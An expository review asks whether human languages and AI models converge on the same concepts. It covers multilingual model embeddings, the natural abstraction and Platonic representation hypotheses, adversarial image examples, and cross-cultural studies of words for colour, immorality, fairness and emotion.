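Chakraborty and colleagues call the weakest results a "collapse", which is too strong for a model that is still right nine times out of ten. But a weakness does show up in the margin that is mostly not visible in the accuracy. When the languages differed, swapping the model's internal representations of the two objects had its largest effect at around layer 20 instead of layer 15, which suggests that the model needs extra steps to bring the two languages together. Closely related languages caused little trouble, with a margin of at least 5 for every combination of English, Dutch and German and for every combination of French, Italian and Spanish.

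Weaker skill in Arabic is the natural explanation here. The objects had clearly different colours, so no answer depended on where a language puts the boundary between two colours. Part of the problem arises before the model processes the text, because the software that cuts it into tokens splits Arabic into more pieces. Arabic prompts took up 28% more tokens than English ones on average, and 12% of them exceeded the model's limit and lost some text. It is hard to say how much this matters, because the paper's figures disagree. The table implies that the margin is 0.90 lower in Arabic than in English when text and question share a language, but the paper's token analysis gives a difference of 2.55.

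### Comparing 196 concepts in 81 languages

The experiments so far cover a few concepts each. *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, October 2026) makes a much broader comparison, covering 196 concepts in 81 languages. The concepts are based on Swadesh lists, which linguists use to collect basic vocabulary such as "dog", "water" and "walk". The embeddings come from two multilingual encoders, which are models that turn text into embeddings but don't write answers. The two encoders are mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT, and XLM-R-large.

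The researchers gave each encoder one word at a time, took the embedding from its last layer, and compared the languages in pairs using representational similarity analysis. They subtracted each correlation from 1 to get a dissimilarity. 0 means all pairs of concepts have the same order, from closest to furthest apart, in both languages, 1 means the two orders are unrelated, and 2 means they are exactly opposite. They sorted the concepts into four groups and averaged the dissimilarities over all 3,240 language pairs.

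| Group | Concepts | mBERT | XLM-R-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socio-cultural | 59 | .874 | .922 |
| Grammar and function | 21 | .892 | .967 |
| Body, people and perception | 67 | .900 | .932 |
| Nature and motion | 49 | .924 | .977 |

In both encoders, languages agreed most on socio-cultural concepts and least on concepts about nature and motion. This is surprising, because customs vary much more from place to place than rivers and dogs do. The difference remained when the researchers moved 22 of the original 207 concepts to other groups, and no single language accounted for it.

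The differences between groups are small compared with each group's distance from full agreement. A dissimilarity of .874 corresponds to a correlation of 0.126, and .977 to 0.023. Shuffling the concepts' labels 2,000 times never produced as good a match, so the agreement isn't chance. But if these correlations reflected how people think, knowing which basic concepts an Icelandic speaker finds alike would tell us almost nothing about which ones a Thai speaker does. More likely, the embeddings measure meaning poorly.

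A low correlation between two languages may reflect the encoder's weaker performance in one of them and not a difference in concepts. Both encoders date from around 2019, are small by current standards, and handle some languages badly. Wang, Qin and Liu had to exclude Javanese because mBERT had given identical embeddings to more than half of its words. A word by itself is also often ambiguous. An encoder given only "back", for example, can't distinguish the part of the body from the direction. Finally, Wang, Qin and Liu used the last layer, whereas Wu and colleagues found that translations are most alike in the middle layers of larger models. A supplementary check on an earlier set of mBERT embeddings is consistent with that finding, since socio-cultural dissimilarity fell to about .828 in the middle layers.

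More distantly related languages matched less well in every group. This may be because related languages have kept similar concepts, but spelling may also contribute. Encoders build words from pieces, so Dutch and Afrikaans words that look alike can get similar embeddings even if their speakers associate different things with them. The study also measured relatedness by how similar the languages' word forms are, which makes the two explanations harder to separate.

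Bill Thompson, Seán Roberts and Gary Lupyan (2020) reached a partly similar result in an earlier comparison. According to Wang, Qin and Liu, the earlier study found that word meanings match better across languages in tightly structured areas such as number and quantity than for natural kinds and common actions. It also linked better matches to cultural and geographic closeness. The two studies agree about natural kinds, but their other categories are only loosely comparable, because the later study puts common actions such as cutting, washing and throwing in its socio-cultural group.

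The name of that group is misleading in other ways, because the group also contains the numbers one to five, five colours, and pairs of opposites such as "long" and "short". Such words have clear relations to one another in any language, which may be why the group matched best. Its few words with a moral use include "good", "bad", "correct" and "kill", and it has no words for harm, fairness or consent. Even a perfect match between two languages on "good" and "bad" would not show which acts their speakers call good.

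## Would any capable learner arrive at human categories?

Unrelated languages have similar colour vocabularies, and multilingual models seem to share many of their representations between languages. Such agreement may have a general explanation in the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world leads many kinds of learner to the same compact summaries. If this is true, an AI could arrive at many human categories without training on human text.

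John Wentworth, who proposed the hypothesis, divided it into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021):

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than a full description of the system.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners find and use roughly the same summaries.

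A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only one number, the gear's angle. Wentworth thinks chaos is a major reason why such summaries exist. When balls bounce around in a sealed box, any slight uncertainty about their positions grows until the positions are unpredictable. Only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box remain predictable, because they stay the same.

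Wentworth sees the first two claims as questions for experiment and hopes much of the third can be proved mathematically. Some of the claims could be true while others are false. The world might have good summaries that people don't use, or people might use summaries that other learners would not. Linguistic relativity mainly casts doubt on human-compatibility, because if languages divide the world differently, "the concepts people use" may not be a single set.

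### What makes a summary natural?

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a precise definition. A latent is a hidden variable that a learner uses to explain what it observes. Suppose the learner observes several separate parts of the world. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for someone who knows the latent, no part gives any further information about another.
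- Redundancy: any one part is enough to work out the latent.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. Measuring any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, so temperature is redundant. Once the temperature is known, the exact motions of the molecules in one chunk reveal almost nothing about those in a distant chunk, so temperature also mediates between the chunks.

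Whether a latent is natural depends on how the learner divides up the world. A single roll of a loaded die gives little information about the die's bias, but 500 rolls give a lot. The bias is therefore close to a natural latent for two batches of 500 rolls, but not for individual rolls.

The central theorem is that, for two parts X₁ and X₂, any mediator Λ determines any redundant variable R.

1. Because R is redundant, one calculation gets it from X₁ and another gets it from X₂. The two answers always match.
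2. Fix the value of Λ. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so the two answers are independent as well.
3. Two independent answers can always match only if neither ever varies. (Two separate coin tosses are certain to agree only if each coin can land just one way.)
4. So once Λ is fixed, R is fixed too.

A natural latent is redundant, so every mediator determines it, which makes translation possible. Suppose Alice thinks about the gas in terms of temperature and Bob uses some other concept. If Bob's concept fully accounts for what the chunks have in common, it contains enough information to work out the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent is guaranteed to be recoverable in this way. Bob could use the complete state of either chunk as his latent, so for the guarantee to hold, Alice's concept must be recoverable from each chunk alone.

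The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on what the parts are, make the same predictions about them, and each have latents that mediate between the parts. These conditions can hold approximately. In one example, someone tosses a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then repeats the process. The two results are usually the same, and the theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

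It is a strong assumption that a person and a machine make identical predictions, since a text-only model observes only words, while a person also observes the things the words describe. The theorem also guarantees only that the information is present in Bob's latent. If that latent is the position and speed of every molecule in a chunk, it determines the temperature, but Bob may never work the temperature out. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition is that learners with limited capacity will use natural latents, because these are the smallest summaries that mediate, but they don't prove this.

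### Colour words on a bike

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with the colour of a bike, which any small patch of a photograph of the bike can reveal. They don't discuss colour words, but extending their example shows when a colour word would count as natural.

Suppose a bike is red, yellow, green or blue, with equal probability, and its paint is visible in every patch. Each patch has its own scratches and dirt, and the patches have only the paint in common. Hue is then a natural latent, because an observer can learn it from any patch and, once they know it, can learn nothing more about one patch by looking at another.

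Suppose a language has one word for red and yellow and another for green and blue. One can still tell from any patch which word applies. But someone who knows only that the word for green and blue applies can see that one patch is green and predict that the next will be green too. The patches share 1 bit of information that the word leaves out, so the word fails the mediation condition.

| What the description gives | Can any patch reveal it? | Information the patches still share |
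|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one word for every hue) | Yes | 2 bits |
| Red or yellow / green or blue | Yes | 1 bit |
| Red / yellow / green or blue | Yes | 0.5 bits |
| The exact hue | Yes | 0 bits |
| The exact hue and the scratches on one patch | No | 0 bits |

Only the exact hue passes both tests. But if all bikes were red or blue, the two-word language would pass too, because each of its words would pick out a single hue. So a word can be natural in one environment and not in another, even for people with identical eyes.

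This makes colour a hard case for the hypothesis. Suppose there are 16 equally likely hues in a row instead of four. Two words that split the row in the middle leave 3 bits of uncertainty about the hue. Moving the boundary one hue to the side leaves 3.01 bits. Neither division passes, and the two are almost equally good. If hue varies continuously, "blue" can't be natural, although hue itself can be. The compression theory of colour naming predicts boundaries better because it also uses the uneven shape of human colour space, people's needs and a penalty for extra words.

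The result is different when things come in clusters. Suppose only the fourth and twelfth hues in the row occur, equally often. Any boundary between them gives a word that passes, and any other boundary leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The distribution of hues now determines which bikes belong together, but not where in the gap the boundary lies. Two learners could classify every bike they have seen the same way and still disagree about the first one painted in a hue from the gap.

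On this reasoning, languages should agree more about animals, which mostly come in distinct kinds, than about colours. The comparisons of word meanings across many languages don't clearly support this, since natural kinds were among the areas that matched worst. However, those studies measured which other words a word resembles, not which things it applies to, so they test the prediction poorly.

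### What cultural differences show

Critics of the hypothesis that any capable learner would arrive at human categories point to differences between cultures. People from different cultures have very similar brains, so if they still end up with different concepts, we might expect an AI, which is far less like any of them, to differ even more. Polynesian navigation, for example, relied on concepts that modern sailors would struggle to follow. Critics also ask which concepts would be the natural ones if an AI that learned from English and one that learned from Chinese ended up with different sets.

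John Maxwell's distinction between two hypotheses answers part of this objection. Under the unique abstraction hypothesis, people and AI will converge on one definitive set of concepts. Under the useful abstraction hypothesis, the range of natural concepts is small enough that an AI which explores widely will probably find the ones people use. Cultural differences count much less against the second hypothesis than against the first, because Polynesian and modern sailors could both have been choosing from the same range.

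Spatial language fits the useful version well because communities differ in which of the three frames of reference they use. Colour fits less well because the boundary between two colours can shift by any amount.

An AI could have access to every concept people use and still default to a different one than they would. GPT-4o, for instance, mostly used the English sense of "in front" and "behind" even in Hausa.

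Wentworth answers the cultural objection by arguing that concepts depend on experience. People who have never seen snow probably have no concept of it, but if they move somewhere snowy they will immediately recognise it as a kind of thing. Wentworth similarly expects that AI may use concepts that are new to people, but that people should be able to learn them, at least until machines have enough computing power to use concepts too large for a human brain.

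The Himba picked up a new color category when they adopted a word for green with the same boundary as in English. But people can learn each other's categories partly because they have the same kind of eyes and brains, so such cases are weak evidence about other kinds of learner.

### Do different goals lead to different categories?

Alfred Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that when learners share concepts, it is almost entirely because they are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form a concept of blue, however long it studies the same scenes as a system with a colour camera. A Sentinel Islander who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one. Harwood expects defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis to dismiss such cases by saying it applies only to learners with similar senses and surroundings. He thinks they will eventually have to require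 similar constraints and goals as well.

The case about goals uses a simple game. A player moves a cursor around a board of 36 squares, each black or white, and can flip the colour of the square under the cursor. One version awards points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. A program could play it perfectly with a separate instruction for each square, but a shorter program would use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". Another version awards points for white squares around the edge and black squares in the middle. A short program for that version needs the concepts "edge" and "middle" instead. The board is the same in both versions, so the difference in concepts comes from the goals.

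Harwood argues that if every such case adds another condition to the hypothesis, the hypothesis gets closer to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

Wentworth replied that only the similar surroundings are necessary. Learners with different senses can converge if they are capable enough, just as people formed useful concepts of infrared light and radio waves without being able to see them. Learners with different goals and constraints should also converge, provided the goals call for general abilities, and Wentworth says that showing they don't would be one of the clearest ways to refute the hypothesis. On this view, each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions. Narrow systems use some of them, and general systems need almost all of them, because correct reasoning that takes little computation has to use them.

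This answers the board game example well, because the game is far too narrow to require general abilities. It also makes the hypothesis testable, at least in principle. But colour fits poorly with the claim that natural abstractions form a discrete set, because nothing in a continuous range of hues marks off one set of categories. A defender could say that hue is natural while colour words are local conventions. A commenter on Harwood's post makes a similar point about length, saying that distance is a natural abstraction but the metre is not. This defence saves the hypothesis but gives up human-compatibility for colour words.

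Another comment is more relevant to AI. Suppose both versions of the game are played on the same board at once. A player rewarded for the top half now has a reason to learn "edge" and "middle", because the other player keeps changing those squares. A system that has to predict people likewise has a reason to learn human categories, whether or not it would have formed them for its own purposes. A language model is roughly in this position, since it is trained to predict what people write.

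In *Natural Abstractions*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023) separate the research programme's hypothesis that many learners acquire similar abstractions from its mathematical account of those abstractions in terms of redundant information. They gave formal proofs of several of the programme's results, but also criticised its progress, research methods and relevance to making AI safe. Their distinction is still useful for judging the later work on natural latents, where the theorem shows that a certain kind of variable translates well but not that any actual learner uses one.

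### When the AI has read our words

Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that convergence is already common. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they had mostly picked out the thing before they heard its name. Neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise.

The first point concerns human babies, who share their parents' biology. The second is hard to interpret because most of the networks learned from human text, captions or labels, and a model that copied human categories would match them just as well as one that found them independently.

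Finding a human category in a language model is only weak evidence that the category is natural, since the model could have picked it up from text. To take invented numbers, suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a category is natural, and a language model would use it with a probability of 95% if it is natural and 90% if it is not. Finding the category in the model raises the researcher's estimate from 50% to only 51%. Now suppose a system that never encountered human language would have the category with a probability of 80% if it is natural and 20% if it is not. Finding it there would raise the estimate from 50% to 80%.

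Agreement between two AI systems has the same weakness if both learned from the web. Their agreement would be better evidence if one had learned only from images and the other only from text, because neither could have copied the other.

### Do image models and language models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the paper's analogy, images and text are both shadows of the same world.

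They first compared 78 vision models and found that those which did well on more tasks were also more alike. Then they compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that the vision model placed closest to it. They did the same for the captions in the language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. If a picture of a bridge and its caption share two of their ten neighbours, the score is 0.2. With 1,024 images, chance gives about 0.01.

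Better language models matched vision models more closely. But the highest score was about 0.16, where perfect agreement would be 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or real disagreement. They suggest three causes of convergence:

- Few representations work well for many tasks at once.
- Larger models are more likely to find the best representation.
- Neural networks tend to prefer simple solutions.

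They also give a mathematical argument based on what occurs together. In an idealised world, certain models learn to make the similarity of a and b equal to

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

apart from a constant. P(a) and P(b) are how often each occurs, and P(a, b) is how often they occur close together. If two colours each appear in 10% of scenes, they should appear together in 1% by chance. If they actually do so in 4%, the ratio is 4 and the similarity, in base 2, is 2. When images and sentences each correspond one-to-one with events in the world, the frequencies are the same in both, so both kinds of model should learn the same similarities.

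Huh and colleagues tried this with colour. They recorded which colours occur together in a collection of small photographs and used this to arrange the colours. The result roughly resembled both the arrangement learned from text and the one in CIELAB, a colour space based on human perception. The photograph version used no words, so it is some of the better evidence that a learner could find the layout of colours without copying it from language. But cameras record light in three bands chosen to suit human eyes, so some of the human layout was probably already in the photographs.

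The one-to-one assumption also removes the issue that linguistic relativity is about. The caption "a blue car" fits both a navy car and a sky-blue one, so it doesn't correspond to a single scene. Russian captions would more often distinguish the two. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real descriptions lose information. They found that longer, more detailed captions made the two kinds of model more alike, as expected if short captions leave out much of what a picture shows.

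### How much of the convergence is real?

The scores turned out to be misleading. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons larger models can score as more alike when they aren't. First, larger models use longer lists of numbers to represent each item, and some similarity measures rise with list length even when the numbers are random. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 30-layer models give 900 chances of a lucky match, compared with 100 for two 10-layer models.

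To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis many times with shuffled pairs of images and captions, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this lowered the correlation between the language model's ability and a common measure of overall similarity from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation with the measure based on shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to which, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Gröger says the remaining differences in global structure matter for alignment.

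In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong distinction. For each model, they linked all the items into one network using the shortest possible set of connections, then counted how many connections two models shared. This count measures structure across the whole collection, and it too increased with model size. Agreement weakened when they also required the distances to match. When a 10% mismatch in distance reduced a connection's weight by about 9%, the overall score kept 83% of its value. When the same mismatch reduced the weight by 61%, the score kept 35%. So models share relationships between items, both near and far, more than they share exact distances.

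Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that two models may pick the same neighbours from only 1,024 images because the set contains nothing closer. With 15 million images, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still far above chance, but it means the two models shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. For a photograph of a car, a vision model might find other cars in the same pose, while a language model might find captions about the same make of car.

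Finding the same ten neighbours among 15 million items is much harder than among 1,024, so some fall in the score between image and text models is expected. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, the score stayed stable. But two vision models still matched closely on the harder test, so the test can still detect agreement. The researchers conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. Text-only models differed from people in a similar way, separating birds from furniture but capturing little of how typical each bird is.

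Broad agreement may also be limited to everyday scenes. In *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match image or sound models with text models without any known pairs. This worked on one of five datasets, a collection of ordinary captioned photographs, and failed on the others, which included environmental sounds, chest X-rays and CT scans. People's habits also have the most influence on both the images and the text in everyday photograph collections, because people choose what to photograph and what to say about it.

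### When convergence is guaranteed

Balestriero and LeCun (2026) proved in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that models are guaranteed to converge under some conditions. Their theorem covers models that learn by placing two related observations close together, such as two photographs of a scene for an image model or two descriptions of a scene for a text model. Two models learn the same arrangement if their pairs connect the same states of the world in the same way and there is only one best solution apart from rotation. One arrangement may be rotated relative to the other, but all the distances are the same.

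If the pairs differ, the theorem limits how far apart the two arrangements can be. A text model that learns from two parts of one sentence tends to represent the writer's choice of words, which no image model can match, but one that learns from separate captions of the same scene can ignore the wording. A small text model that learned from such captions scored 0.184 against a vision model on the Wikipedia test, compared with 0.154 for a language model about 660 times larger.

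This supports the idea that the world can lead very different learners to the same representation. But it also shows that the representation depends heavily on what training treats as "the same thing". A model trained on pairs of photographs of any two blue cars learns to ignore the difference between navy and sky blue, while a model trained only on pairs showing the same car has to keep that difference. The theorem guarantees agreement between learners whose training already groups things in the same way.

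### Categories that come apart under pressure

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 post, takes the middle position that learners converge on similar concepts when they face similar data and similar pressures, such as the need to save memory, but that a learner that works differently may arrive at different ones. It compares concepts to the bodies of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately but have similar shapes because both animals have to swim fast. That shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which don't have one, look quite different.

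In the post's main example, an ordinary image classifier and a person both correctly identify a photograph of an apple. But a computer can search for a tiny change to the photograph that makes the classifier confidently label it a toaster, while people still see the apple with a little noise. According to the post, people and the classifier also disagree about the image a computer finds when it searches for the one the classifier rates as most like an apple.

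To see how such tiny changes can work, suppose a simplified classifier scores "toaster" by adding up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by 1 or −1. Random noise of 0.01 per pixel mostly cancels out and typically changes the total by about 1. A program with access to the weights can instead raise or lower each pixel by 0.01 so that every change moves the total in the same direction, which changes it by 100. Ordinary photographs almost never vary in this way, so testing the classifier on them wouldn't expose the problem. Similarly, in the row of hues with an empty gap, two learners agreed about every existing bike but could still disagree about the next one.

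The post also describes a partial remedy by Fort and a colleague, who trained classifiers on several versions of each image at different resolutions and required the answers to be consistent. Attacks on these classifiers made changes that people could recognise. One attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the white areas as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and giving it spikes.

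The post treats this as evidence that human-like categories depend on a particular design. The example also fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the ordinary classifiers may just have been poor learners, and fixing a weakness moved them towards human categories. It clearly shows that agreement on ordinary photographs is not enough to infer stable boundaries.

The two hypotheses can be hard to tell apart. A commenter on the post argues that the pressures to predict well and to use few resources are close to universal. If learners need nothing else in common to form the same abstractions, convergent abstractions and natural ones are nearly the same thing. The natural abstraction hypothesis is much weaker if learners also need similar bodies, goals or network designs.

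### Separating copying from convergence

A better test would let a learner find a human category without being able to copy it. Several comparisons could do this, and the table shows what each explanation predicts for them.

| Comparison | If models copy | If learners converge |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "blue" and "green" with one made-up word throughout the training text | The model treats the two as one category | It still separates them, because skies and leaves occur in different contexts |
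| Train identical models on languages that divide the same range differently | Each model follows its own language | The models share a division that at least one language lacks |
| Train models on sensor data without words or labels | Nothing makes them match people | They match people anyway |
| Search for the items that best fit a category | People reject many of the results | People accept most of them |

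None of these tests is decisive alone. In the first, some copying would still be possible because the surrounding text comes from people who distinguish blue from green. In the second, the models would need to be equally skilled in both languages. In the last, a very good copy of a human category would also pass.

The third comparison has the most evidence so far, but the results are mixed. Infants seem to group colours before they can name them, but macaques did not share the human colour categories. Vision networks trained without captions or object labels have learned some human-like colour boundaries and object groupings. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studies systems even further from language, which learn to predict how a visual scene changes. It found that the models converge somewhat, within limits set by their architecture. The next step would be to check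 whether the concepts they share are also human ones.

Wentworth originally proposed training systems in a simulated world where researchers can calculate the useful summaries in advance. They could then vary the systems' senses, goals and memory one at a time, which would also test Harwood's objection directly. If general-purpose systems with very different goals kept finding the same summaries, copying could not be the reason.

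For colour, the training images should come from instruments that record the full spectrum and point in directions nobody has chosen, because a photographer who picks out a ripe fruit against green leaves has already done some of the sorting that the learner is supposed to do.

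## Do human languages draw the same lines around moral and emotional concepts?

To test whether an AI has arrived at a human category, researchers need a human category to compare it with. This is fairly easy for "blue", because people can point to the chips they mean on a colour chart. No similar chart exists for wrongs, and speakers of different languages may disagree about which wrongs are immoral. If so, an AI could match English speakers perfectly and still get the category wrong for Chinese speakers.

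### "Immoral" in English and Chinese

In *Immorality East and West*, Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015) compared how Chinese and Western people use the word "immoral". The usual Chinese translation is *bu daode*, which the researchers checked with 47 bilingual students in Hong Kong. Of the 16 students asked to supply a translation, 15 wrote *bu daode*. The other 31 all preferred it to a word that can also mean "evil".

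In the first study, about 600 students in five cities gave examples of what a "really immoral" person does. Stealing was the most common answer in Vancouver and Melbourne. In Shanghai it was littering, followed by spitting in the street. Killing was among the ten most common answers in both Western cities, but almost no Chinese students mentioned it.

Murder may just not have come to mind, so the second study gave 480 students the same list of 26 acts and asked them to call each one immoral, "Wrong, but immoral isn't the best word", or not wrong at all. The table shows how many chose "immoral" for some of the acts. The Western students were from Canada and Australia.

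| Act | Western | Hong Kong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitting in the street | 11% | 42% | 70% |
| Swearing loudly in public | 16% | 35% | 75% |
| Being disrespectful to one's parents | 30% | 59% | 74% |
| Casual sex with many people | 17% | 76% | 64% |
| Cheating on one's spouse | 83% | 92% | 79% |
| Stealing | 83% | 72% | 56% |
| Killing a person | 81% | 75% | 42% |

Of the Beijing students, 42% called killing "immoral", and the other 58% all said it was wrong but that "immoral" wasn't the best word for it.

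In a third study, 128 Americans and 315 people in mainland China rated how harmful and how uncivilised each act was. Among Americans, the share of people who called an act immoral correlated more strongly with its harmfulness (0.92) than with its incivility (0.75). Among the Chinese participants, it correlated far more strongly with incivility (0.83) than with harmfulness (0.27). The two groups disagreed about what "immoral" covers, even though they largely agreed about which acts were harmful (a correlation of 0.80) and both put killing near the top of the six-point scale.

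Buchtel and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from Confucian ethics, in which people build good character through small daily acts of courtesy and leave serious crimes to the law. The results from Hong Kong support a cultural explanation over a linguistic one. Students there answered in Chinese about the same word, but how often they gave each kind of example correlated at 0.58 with the answers from Melbourne and only 0.15 with those from Shanghai.

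In *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018) tested whether a Chinese word other than *bu daode* might better translate "immoral", and found that none of the words they studied matched it. They asked people to list examples of several kinds of bad behaviour. In English, the ten most common examples of "immoral" and of "uncultured" behaviour had only stealing in common. In Chinese, the lists for *bu daode* and *bu wenming* (uncultured) shared seven of their top ten. The researchers also tried *bu lunli*, which concerns duties in human relationships, and *bu hefa* (illegal). The list for *bu hefa* had the most in common with the American list for "immoral", since both included killing, stealing, cheating and rape.

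The lists exaggerate the contrast because people write down the examples that come to mind first. Killing appeared in 82% of the American lists for "immoral" and in only one Chinese list for *bu daode*, but when Buchtel and colleagues asked Beijing students about killing directly, 42% agreed that it was *bu daode*.

### Is there a word for "fair"?

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues that the English word "fair" has no close equivalent in many languages, including some closely related to English. German borrowed the word from English, and French *juste* is closer to "just". English speakers call queue-jumping unfair, but "unjust" sounds too grand. According to Wierzbicka, "fair" reflects a particular view of how people who each want something for themselves should treat one another. She concludes that psychologists who describe a sense of fairness as a human universal are attributing an English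 concept to everyone else.

The usual reply is that people can have a concept without a word for it, as English speakers do with the two blues that Russian names separately. A child whose language has no word for "fair" may still object to getting the smallest slice of cake. Wierzbicka's own method allows for this, because she defines words like "fair" using simple ones, such as "good", "bad" and "people", that she believes every language has. If she is right, speakers of any language could express the idea in a few sentences.

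The reply shows that a missing word doesn't prove a missing concept, but not that people without the word group the same cases together. English speakers apply "unfair" to a loaded die, a biased referee and a low wage, which have nothing visible in common. A child who protests about the cake may only be objecting to getting less. To find out whether the child has the English concept, a researcher would also have to see how the child reacts to the die and the referee.

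A similar dispute concerns morality as a whole. Dranseika and colleagues report Wierzbicka's claim that some languages have no word for "morality", although they have words for "right" and "wrong". The philosopher Edouard Machery takes this as evidence that the division between moral and other rules is not basic to human thought, since otherwise every language would probably mark it. The inference is reasonable but weak, for the same reason. Studies that describe an act without a word for "immoral" are better evidence. Dranseika and colleagues mention one of their own, in which Chinese participants were more likely than Americans to treat breaches of convention as moral wrongs.

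### Emotions that share a word

Jackson and colleagues (2019) compared emotion words across 2,474 languages in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*. They used colexification, which occurs when a language has one word for two related concepts. Persian, for example, has a word that covers both grief and regret, while Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one that covers grief and anxiety. If many languages use one word for the same two emotions, their speakers probably find those emotions alike, though an overlap in a single language may be an accident, as with the two meanings of "bank" in English.

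Jackson and colleagues turned these overlaps into a network of emotions for each language family and found that the networks varied considerably. In Austronesian languages, for instance, surprise was close to fear, whereas in Tai-Kadai languages, which include Thai, it was closer to hope. Geographically closer families had more similar networks, so contact between communities may account for some of the pattern.

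In all the language families, words mainly separated emotions by whether they feel pleasant or unpleasant and by how much they stir up the body. This resembles the findings on colour, where languages divide a similar underlying space in different ways. But fear and anger are both unpleasant and both make the heart race, so a learner that picked up only these two dimensions would barely distinguish them, even though the difference matters when deciding how to treat a frightened or angry person.

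Like Whorf's evidence from Hopi, the study's evidence about words doesn't establish how speakers think. Persian has a word that covers both grief and regret, but its speakers may still distinguish the two, just as English speakers distinguish loving a spouse from loving pizza. The comparison also depends on dictionaries and word lists, whose compilers had to decide which foreign word to treat as equivalent to "anger". John Lucy made the same objection to Berlin and Kay's work on colour.

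### The footbridge in a foreign language

Even when people agree on what a word covers, the language they are using might change their moral judgement. Psychologists have tested this with the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway train will hit five people unless someone pushes a heavy man off a bridge into its path, killing him. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, found that people were more willing to push him when they read the dilemma in a foreign language than in their native one. The share willing to push rose from 20% to 33% in the first experiment (317 people) and from 18% to 44% in the second (725 people).

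The second experiment also tested whether the effect depended on the particular language. Native Spanish speakers chose to push the man more often in English (47%) than in Spanish (19%), while native English speakers chose to push him more often in Spanish (40%) than in English (18%). The effect came from using a foreign language rather than from English or Spanish itself, so we can learn little from it about how languages divide up moral concepts.

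People might also answer more randomly in a language they find difficult, which would push the 18% up towards 50%. Costa and colleagues checked this with a milder dilemma, in which the person can save the five by switching the train to a track where it will kill one. About 80% chose to do so in either language, whereas more random answers would have lowered that figure in the difficult language.

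Later work suggests that the effect is usually much smaller. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 97 results from 9,672 people and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. It found an effect of 0.32 for dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, like the footbridge, and no reliable effect for less direct ones. In comparison, the footbridge effect in the second experiment by Costa and colleagues was about 0.7 by a standard conversion.

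Two other meta-analyses also found an effect but differ on who shows it. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) found that people who knew the foreign language better were less likely to sacrifice the one person. *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi, Gatti and colleagues, 2021) found that fluency made no difference but the similarity between the two languages did. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) found no effect on moral decisions in either of two preregistered studies, but in the first, people using a foreign language took longer to decide, felt less sure of their answers and changed them more often.

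Costa and colleagues think a foreign language weakens the emotional reaction to pushing someone. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found that using a foreign language weakened emotions in both dilemmas but changed judgements only in the footbridge one, and that the weaker emotions did not explain the change. They suggest instead that people have less access to social and moral norms in a foreign language because they learned those norms in their native language. This would also explain why, according to *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), people judge acts such as jumping a queue less harshly in a foreign language.

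On a third account, a foreign language weakens both sides of the dilemma. Bialek, Milczarski and colleagues (2025), in *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral*, illustrate this with invented numbers. In the footbridge dilemma, the rule against harming people starts with a strength of 10 and the wish to save more lives with a strength of 8. If a foreign language reduces both by a quarter, to 7.5 and 6, the rule's lead shrinks from 2 to 1.5. When the two start equal, as in the milder dilemma, they stay equal and judgements don't change.

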